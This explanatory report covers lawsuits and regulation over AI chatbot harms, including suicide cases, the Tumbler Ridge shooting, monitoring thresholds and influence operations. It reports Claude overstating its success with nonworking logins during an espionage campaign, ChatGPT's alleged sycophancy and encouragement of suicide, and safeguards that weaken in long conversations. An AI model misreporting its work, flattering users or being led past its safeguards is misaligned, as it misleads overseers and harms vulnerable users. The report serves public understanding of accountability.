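That account helps the plaintiffs show that OpenAI knew how the problem arises and could replace a model within days, but it does not show what caused any particular death. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so his parents have to prove that the earlier version was defective.

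The second alleged weakness is that safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but break its rules after many messages over a long time, so a tester who sends only single alarming questions would not see the fault. One likely reason is that hundreds of messages in one mood can outweigh what the model learned from training on shorter conversations.

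### Is ChatGPT a product, and was it defective?

A claimant in strict product liability must prove that there was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused harm and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. In its court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the strict liability claims fail, though the families could still try to prove negligence.

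*Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) found that American trial courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. One California judge dismissed a claim against Facebook because Facebook was more like a service than a product. A federal judge in the same state declined to classify social media platforms as a whole and asked instead whether each disputed function resembled a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that a true service involves individual work for a particular customer, whereas platforms give the same mass-produced software to billions of people. This argument fits ChatGPT only partly, because everyone gets the same software but each conversation is different, and the families say the conversations did the damage.

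California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Claimants often support their case by describing a safer design that the maker could have used. The families could propose a rule that ends a conversation when it shows signs of danger, or one that alerts a parent, and the two sides could then argue about whether it would have worked. This does not require the families to explain the model's individual word choices. Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, has written that nobody can say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, so an engineer cannot point to a faulty line of code behind a reply.

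### Causation and OpenAI's defences

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A user's suicide is therefore not, by itself, evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. The claimant has to show that the conversations were a substantial factor in the death, based on what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded.

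In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, which had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both points are relevant but not conclusive, because a vulnerable person can still be harmed, and a dangerous reply can do harm even if a hundred others were good. Mathias Habib's father has anticipated the first point, alleging that his son had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no other cause.

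American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though exceptions vary by state. A suit brought in October 2026 avoids that obstacle. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after reducing her anti-seizure medicine on a schedule ChatGPT designed. If a doctor can testify that the reduction killed her, causation will be much easier to prove, because the advice and the injury concern the same drug.

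OpenAI next relied on its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited use of ChatGPT for self-harm and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. It therefore attributed Adam's death to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". The claim that the use was unforeseeable is difficult to accept. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse that it can foresee. The terms of use are also a weak defence because Californian law lets minors disown most contracts, and American courts have long refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability for injuries to consumers.

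OpenAI also invoked Section 230, an American law that protects internet companies from liability for content that other people provide. This defence is difficult to apply to ChatGPT because it composes its own replies, much as Google's model composed the summaries in the Munich case. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots by June 2026. The First Amendment may be a stronger defence, because Conway left that issue open and her case settled before she returned to it.

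The last element, damage, is beyond dispute when somebody has died. Claimants who survived must show an injury as well as distress, and a diagnosis of psychosis is likely to be central to their cases.

### What the saved conversations prove

These families have better evidence than most people harmed by a language model, because a ChatGPT account normally keeps the whole conversation. The Raines found Adam's conversations on his phone. In their complaint, they counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam, and alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

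Those flags could matter more than the transcript. If the company's software recognised the danger while the conversation was going on, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have detected it. (Suits over users who attacked other people depend even more heavily on what the company had noticed.)

A complete transcript also helps the defence. OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting selectively and gave the court the full conversations under seal. Mathias's father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Counting words is a crude method, because it shows that the subject kept coming up but not how it affected Mathias.

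The transcript does not include the exact version of the model, the instructions that OpenAI had given it or the results of its safety tests. Only the company has this evidence, and American claimants get it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Families may not even have the conversations at first. The Habibs waited three months for news while Lebanese police examined Mathias's devices.

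### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can sue without tying their case to one death. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at the same time.

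The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceptively advertised its product as safe, particularly to parents, while knowing that it could encourage suicide and delusions or give dangerous medical advice. They cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app, and they describe sycophancy as a way to keep people in conversation. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

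Under consumer protection laws, a state can generally seek penalties and an order to change a company's conduct by proving that the company's claims were misleading. It does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest thing for the families to prove. But penalties usually go to the state, so a victory might make ChatGPT safer without compensating anyone who sued in San Francisco.

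### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or through the cloud, which settles for Europe the American argument over whether it is a service. The directive's preamble expressly includes AI systems, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes a chatbot would probably bring it under the new ones.

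The directive still leaves room for a dispute similar to the one in *Garcia*, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful home remedy did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The remedy, for rheumatic pain, told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's advice is information too. The obvious reply is that a family would be complaining about software that produces false sentences, not about a single false sentence as the newspaper's readers did, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new text.

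Claimants must still prove defect, damage and causation, but the directive helps them in two ways. Suppose a German teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. If his parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of long conversations, while protecting trade secrets. This power makes a bigger difference in Europe than it would in America, because many European courts give claimants little access to an opponent's files.

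If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. It must do the same if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The two sides would dispute whether suicide is typical of a sycophantic chatbot. If the case is technically complex and proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

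Developers cannot use contract terms to exclude this liability, which rules out one of OpenAI's defences. They may avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that exception. A company would find it awkward to use the exception for sycophancy after OpenAI's public account of the problem in April 2025.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It leaves out purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, so it would not help the mother with her €600, the Munich publishers or a job applicant rejected by biased software.

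In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of those people. It would have covered fault-based claims, giving claimants a right to evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants outside the product rules now depend on each country's ordinary negligence law, under which they may have to prove that a company was careless without being able to see its records.

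### When the company cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for protection under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law in Delaware on 12 October 2026, so claimants who win against it may not be paid in full. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell itself while a court protects it from creditors, and it automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are paid after lenders who hold security over the company's assets, and after the costs of the bankruptcy. Any insurance the company holds may provide a separate source of money.

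The company auctioned its platform and reported a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). If 100 families had valid claims of $5 million each, they would receive about six cents per dollar owed, even if all of a $32 million sale went to them. A buyer in such a sale can often take the business free of old claims, so the app might keep running while the people it had harmed shared whatever money remained.

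Conversations made up much of what was for sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stores every exchange on its servers, so the records that could help a family prove its case are also an asset for creditors. Garcia (2025) had warned US senators about this stored information, testifying that the chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

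The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale in November. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The data included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, and the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed at that point had been created a day before the company chose it. The company later announced that the buyer would receive adults' data but not minors' accounts or data, which answers part of the states' objection. Who will keep the minors' conversations is also important, because some of them may be evidence and a court may have to order their preservation.

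Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case as an alleged component manufacturer matters in practice because Google may be able to pay damages if the app's owner cannot. The new EU directive similarly makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable along with the maker of the finished product. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to, and it does not require developers to carry insurance.

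Insurance is the usual answer to this problem, but insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Insurers particularly fear that, unlike house fires, which mostly happen one at a time, one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day.

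These exclusions may affect deployers more than developers. A hospital or school that adds a chatbot to its website may assume its general liability policy covers injuries, and learn otherwise only when a family sues. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling separate cover for malfunctioning AI tools in 2025. But deployers have to know they need it, and those short of money may go without.

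## Threats the company had seen: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had discovered that she was discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. Its staff read the conversations, and the company closed her account but did not tell the police.

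Most of the families suing in San Francisco's state court blame ChatGPT for harm to the person using it. The Tumbler Ridge victims had no part in the conversations, and their central complaint is that OpenAI did not call the police. Their cases focus on account monitoring, one of the main tools developers have against misuse.

### What OpenAI admits

After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the closed account in February, Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, the company's vice president of global policy wrote to him that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI discovered the attacker's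 second account only after her name became public. Its software for recognising banned users who return had missed her.

In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of how readily the software raises a flag. It also said it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the town's newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

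These statements establish that OpenAI knew about the conversations and did not report them to anyone. OpenAI did not concede in the statements that the law required a report, and it has since denied in court that the law required one.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier said OpenAI had walked away from mediation before they sued (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September.

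The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the September lawsuits by people at the school also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the reviewers and that Altman approved the decision. One of the complaints makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but do not know it at first hand.

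Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane was not involved in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, and that public relations played no part. In the denial Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the reviewers recommended a report. According to The Logic, the *Wall Street Journal* had found that employees discussed alerting the police. That makes a disagreement among staff plausible, but it does not show who settled it or why.

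British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, support for victims, and the demolition and replacement of the school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) sets out the complaint's eight claims and what remains untested in each. They include failure to warn the police and negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know to be dangerous. OpenAI can answer that it did not know about the second account. The province also accuses the company of aiding and abetting the shooting, which is harder to prove because it depends on what OpenAI actually knew and intended.

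Another claim, negligent undertaking, applies when someone takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly. The province argues that OpenAI had publicly promised to detect threats and refer them. The province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on that promise.

All the claims about the missing report face the same difficulty in proving causation. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." To prove this, the province needs evidence of what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, and whether their response would still have made a difference eight months later. OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in a Canadian court because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. It may later cite the same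 factors to argue that other people could have prevented the attack.

### How a flag becomes a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous users. Software scans conversations first. Classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as planning violence, do much of this scanning. If the estimate exceeds a chosen level, the software flags the conversation. Other programs check for forbidden terms or compare files with known illegal ones.

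Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, what came before it, and the user's behaviour over time. The context matters because a novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another.

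Only a small share of cases reach the investigators, who assess the risk against a list of criteria and consult mental-health experts on difficult cases. If the risk meets OpenAI's threshold, the company contacts the police, who may still struggle to find users who conceal their identity.

The earliest detailed threshold for referring a user to the police comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the company closed the attacker's account. Under that threshold, reviewers must find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI "may" then refer the case. By April 2026, OpenAI's policy was to notify the police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". More importantly, under the newer policy a risk can count as imminent even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date.

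It is unclear whether this change came before or after the attack. O'Leary wrote in the letter that the work on new criteria took place "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If the change came first, OpenAI had a rule that would have led it to report the attacker while there was still time to stop her, but did not apply it to her account, which it had already closed. O'Leary did not promise a review of old cases in the letter. Such a review would be much easier than scanning everyone's conversations again, because staff would only need to check accounts already closed for violence.

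### Why most flags are false

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. Attackers are so rare that only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the classifier is very accurate.

Under a law that made developers report every flag, the police would therefore receive 100,000 reports about harmless people along with those about 90 attackers. Officers would have little reason to treat any one report as urgent, and some of the people they visited would be ill or frightened.

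If human reviewers correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 80 per cent of the true ones, the police would receive 72 reports about attackers and 1,000 about harmless people, so about one report in 15 would be correct. The reviewers would also wrongly dismiss the flags on 18 attackers. At 15 minutes per flag, the review would take about 15 people working for a year, which a large company could afford.

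Looser criteria, like those OpenAI adopted, lead to more reports of both attackers and harmless people. If reviewers now referred 81 of the 90 attackers to the police but dismissed only 97 per cent of the false flags, the police would hear about nine more attackers and 2,000 more harmless people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how a police visit affects a harmless person and how often a report prevents an attack. There is little public evidence on either.

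This arithmetic is a good reason not to report every flag, but if the plaintiffs are right, it does not explain why OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge conversations. The plaintiffs say that trained reviewers had already read the conversations and concluded that the danger was real. If so, a law requiring a report whenever reviewers reach that conclusion would have covered this case, while one that left the final decision to executives might have changed nothing.

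Developers already report child sexual abuse material in large numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. The material itself is illegal, software can recognise known images, and the clearing house sorts the reports before they reach the police. Assessing a threat of violence means predicting what someone will do, and no similar body exists to sort reports of such threats. The page gives no figure for OpenAI's referrals of violent users, so outsiders cannot see how the looser criteria have changed the number.

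### The duty to warn

In the US, people generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence. The main exception the plaintiffs rely on comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and the student killed her.

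The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to the patient's potential victim. A therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or who should have by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or calling the police. The university had objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that warnings would destroy patients' trust. The court took both objections seriously but decided that the danger to life mattered more.

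Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That is a fair objection to the comparison with therapy, but the plaintiffs have a better argument that doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police, and calling would have taken very little effort.

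The plaintiffs also face the difficulty that Tarasoff was an identifiable person. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn in the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and killed one soon after his release. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims. OpenAI relies on this limit in a motion described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the reviewers saw a threat to "real people", but that does not mean OpenAI could have named a victim. The limit makes sense when the only remedy is to warn the victim, but less sense when the company could have called the police, who need to know who is dangerous more than who might be attacked.

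A duty based on what a developer has seen could also discourage it from looking. A therapist cannot avoid hearing a patient, but a developer could monitor fewer conversations or stop having staff read them. A court could respond by making developers answer for threats they should have found, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists. But a developer that feared liability for every missed attacker would report far too many harmless people. A duty limited to cases in which staff have read the conversations and judged the danger real seems easier to defend, though it would need a separate rule requiring developers to monitor conversations.

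OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This argument is relevant to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It is less convincing against the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police, because a duty to report a threat would not stop ChatGPT from writing anything.

### Florida's cases and its proposed law

OpenAI has made a related argument about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and a woman has sued the company in federal court. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

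The first half of this defence is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had read the attacker's conversations. In Florida the plaintiff may have to show that the gunman's questions should have alerted the company, and individual questions about guns or a university campus can look ordinary.

Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, separate from the state's consumer protection lawsuit, and has proposed a new law. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, companies whose chatbots participate in crimes would face heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor to check that they were changing their conduct. Such a law could spare victims the argument over *Tarasoff*, but much would depend on what counts as participating. Developers would have to refuse many harmless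 requests if it included answering a factual question that a library book could also answer. If it covered only what a chatbot writes, a company whose chatbot refused to help could still escape liability when its staff told nobody about the threat.

### The dispute over the conversations

Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone, but the Tumbler Ridge victims could not do the same because the account belonged to their attacker. When announcing the province's lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general said that the province had asked OpenAI for the records and the company had refused.

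Police can obtain conversations by legal order. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for account content and disclosed data in response to 62. But police have to know whose conversations to request, and before an attack the developer may be the only organisation that knows.

After the conversations entered the court files, OpenAI and the other defendants tried to keep them sealed. They cited the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when some companies may disclose their users' messages. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds. No Canadian authority had asked for secrecy, and the province, which secrecy was supposed to protect, opposed it. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She allowed the parties to black out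 instructions for making weapons and references to living third parties, and left the treatment of the complete logs for later argument.

The decision matters because each side accuses the other of giving a misleading picture. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they may weaken its defence against the claim about the police. If many of the refused requests were violent, OpenAI's own system had repeatedly detected the danger.

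Many of the conversations became public on 8 December. According to *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026), the attacker told ChatGPT as early as December 2024 that she wanted to carry out a historic shooting. The flags that led to the ban came six months later. If nothing flagged the earlier message, the first failure was in the software and the second was the decision in June.

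### Privacy and who should decide

Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might call the police, Al-Sibai reported in the magazine *Futurism*. Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, many people were angry that OpenAI had not called the police about the shooter. As the Canadian government threatened a new law, BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes experts urging caution because wider reporting would also mean wider surveillance by companies and the state.

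Part of the concern is that developers would report some people by mistake. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them, sometimes because they are not ready to tell a person. If they expect a police visit, they may stop, and miss a reply that could have directed them to a doctor. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not reporting users who might harm themselves.

Dangerous users may also switch to other models. OpenAI says that the attacker disliked its newer safeguards, wrote that she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. If she had run an open-weight model on her own computer, no developer could have seen the conversations. This limits what monitoring can achieve, but it is a weak reason to ignore threats that a developer has already found.

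A developer also has its own reasons not to report customers. Reporting too many may drive the rest away, and reporting one may reveal that its product had discussed murder with them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. The law clinic CIPPIC argues that Canada needs enforceable duties because OpenAI's promises after the attack were voluntary and came without a plan for meeting them. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned Canadian law on online harm.

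According to CIPPIC, one idea discussed in Canada is to have Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. This would take the decision away from a company with a stake in it, and unlike statutory incident reporting, it could happen before anyone was hurt. It would also let more strangers read private conversations, most of them written by people who were never going to attack anyone. Limiting the experts to cases that a developer's reviewers had judged serious would reduce that intrusion, but the experts would then not see conversations from attackers whom the reviewers had dismissed.

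## Covert campaigns: tracing text to a model and an account

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, everyone knew who the attacker was, and the argument was about what OpenAI should have done with her account. People who run covert political campaigns hide their names and locations, and their readers usually don't know that a language model helped write the text. An investigator can start from the accounts, which only the developer can see, or from the text, which may contain a watermark (a statistical pattern added to generated text so that a detector can recognise it).

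### Two campaigns behind false fronts

The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column about the war with Iran credited to Ervin B. Hoskins, a fictitious freelance writer. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed the ChatGPT accounts of an Iranian group that used the name, along with those of an unrelated Russian group.

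The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names in roughly a dozen outlets. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), members gave ChatGPT a draft and an outlet's submission guidelines, approved the changes it suggested, and then had it write the covering email to the editor. Readers did not know who was making the articles' claims, which were not necessarily false. The group also posted batches of comments on social media, but these drew few likes, many of them from the group's own accounts.

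The Russian group mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented director called Mia Clark, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know who they worked for. It also spread forgeries. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

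According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see ChatGPT producing campaign material. The researchers in Latin America wrote most of the center's articles themselves. Much of the published text therefore contained no traces of a model for a detection method to find.

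### What linked the accounts, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI had fairly ordinary evidence of where the accounts were based, including the language of their prompts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that prompts from the Russian accounts were mostly in Russian and those from the Iranian accounts mostly in Persian. Both groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but the accounts still appeared to originate in Russia and Iran.

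The contents of the conversations revealed more. The Russian group's reports discussed staff wages, hiring and dismissals, and OpenAI concluded from them that the group controlled the Social Research Center rather than merely watching it, a connection the center's website did not disclose.

OpenAI was much less sure who employed the group. Its members asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for work that others had already attributed to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). But the group also took credit for events it had no part in, so its claims are poor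 evidence of who it was. A contractor or a rival might also ask about Politology. OpenAI did not settle the question. It also named nobody behind the Iranian campaign, saying only that it resembled the work of a company paid to run such campaigns.

Outsiders could check much of the Iranian case because OpenAI published the seven false names. The Washington Post traced the Hoskins column to PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the Florida newspaper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check the author's identity. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), Meta had found another of the names, Michael Harrison, when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March. This is useful corroboration because Meta has its own records.

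Some of the other evidence is harder to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots in which Instagram listed the Hoskins account as based in Iran and X showed a connection through a West Asian version of its app. Both accounts now appear to be suspended, so readers must rely on the screenshots. The fact-checks and denials in Latin America prove that false stories circulated, but not who invented them. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that a particular byline belonged to a given ChatGPT account.

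Evidence occasionally comes from elsewhere. In July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner obtained two invoices, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, belonging to a man whom its report *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* describes as a key figure in Politology's work in the Central African Republic. The report does not establish any connection between the invoices and the accounts OpenAI closed. OpenAI could presumably check quickly by comparing the payment details, which an outsider cannot do.

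Closing the accounts had limited effect. OpenAI had closed all the Iranian accounts by August 2026, but the latest article it found under the false names appeared in October. An editor may have been slow to publish an old submission, or the group may have moved to another model. OpenAI passed information to the authorities, but so far the only known consequence for the people responsible is that they lost their accounts.

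### An espionage campaign and a missing method

Anthropic's best-known threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a more serious offence, in which a group used the company's model Claude to break into computer networks. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people approved the main steps. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it while closing accounts, and notified the authorities and some of the targets.

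Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence". SC Media pointed out that the report did not explain how the company reached that conclusion or list the technical signs that would let others test it, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed it at the time. The attribution may well be right, but readers could not judge how strong the evidence was. OpenAI's account of the Social Research Center at least described the wage discussions behind its inference.

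The espionage case also shows why a developer's records need to be checked against evidence from the targets. Claude often overstated its success, and sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so an investigator who relied on its reports would have counted too many break-ins. The targets' computers hold a better record of what the group accessed, which is why it matters that Anthropic contacted the affected organisations.

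### How far to trust a company's threat report

A threat report has advantages over journalism because the developer sees the preparation as well as the result. Mina gives an example from Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which someone gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist so that it could imitate him in private conversations. The recipients did not know about the imitation, and a journalist who saw only the messages could hardly have discovered the collection of posts used to produce them.

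The developer also decides which cases the public hears about. Anthropic states in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases are the most notable ones it found over about eight months, not typical misuse. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for warning people, but the reports can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Statistics need the same caution. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* repeats a figure from Anthropic that 67.3 per cent of 832 accounts had used AI to write malicious software. Those roughly 560 accounts are ones that Anthropic caught, and criminals who avoided detection or used something else may behave quite differently.

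A developer may also have a stake in the subject of its report. In June 2026 OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about Chinese campaigns that criticised data centres and OpenAI itself. The campaigns may be real, but OpenAI wants to build data centres and benefits when the public associates opposition to them with a foreign government. It also selected and interpreted the evidence.

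Anthropic acknowledges that each developer sees only its own service. If a group plans in one chatbot, writes in another and translates in a third, no single company sees the whole campaign. Companies can see more of it by comparing their findings. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI drew a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and a group whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Evidence from two companies with separate records is more persuasive than evidence from one, although the companies share some commercial interests.

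In Bovens's terms, these reports mostly provide information rather than accountability, because no forum can demand the underlying records and impose consequences if a report is wrong. Confidential inspection by an independent body would partly address this without making users' conversations public. Until then, findings that others have confirmed, such as the false bylines, deserve more weight than claims about which government gave the orders.

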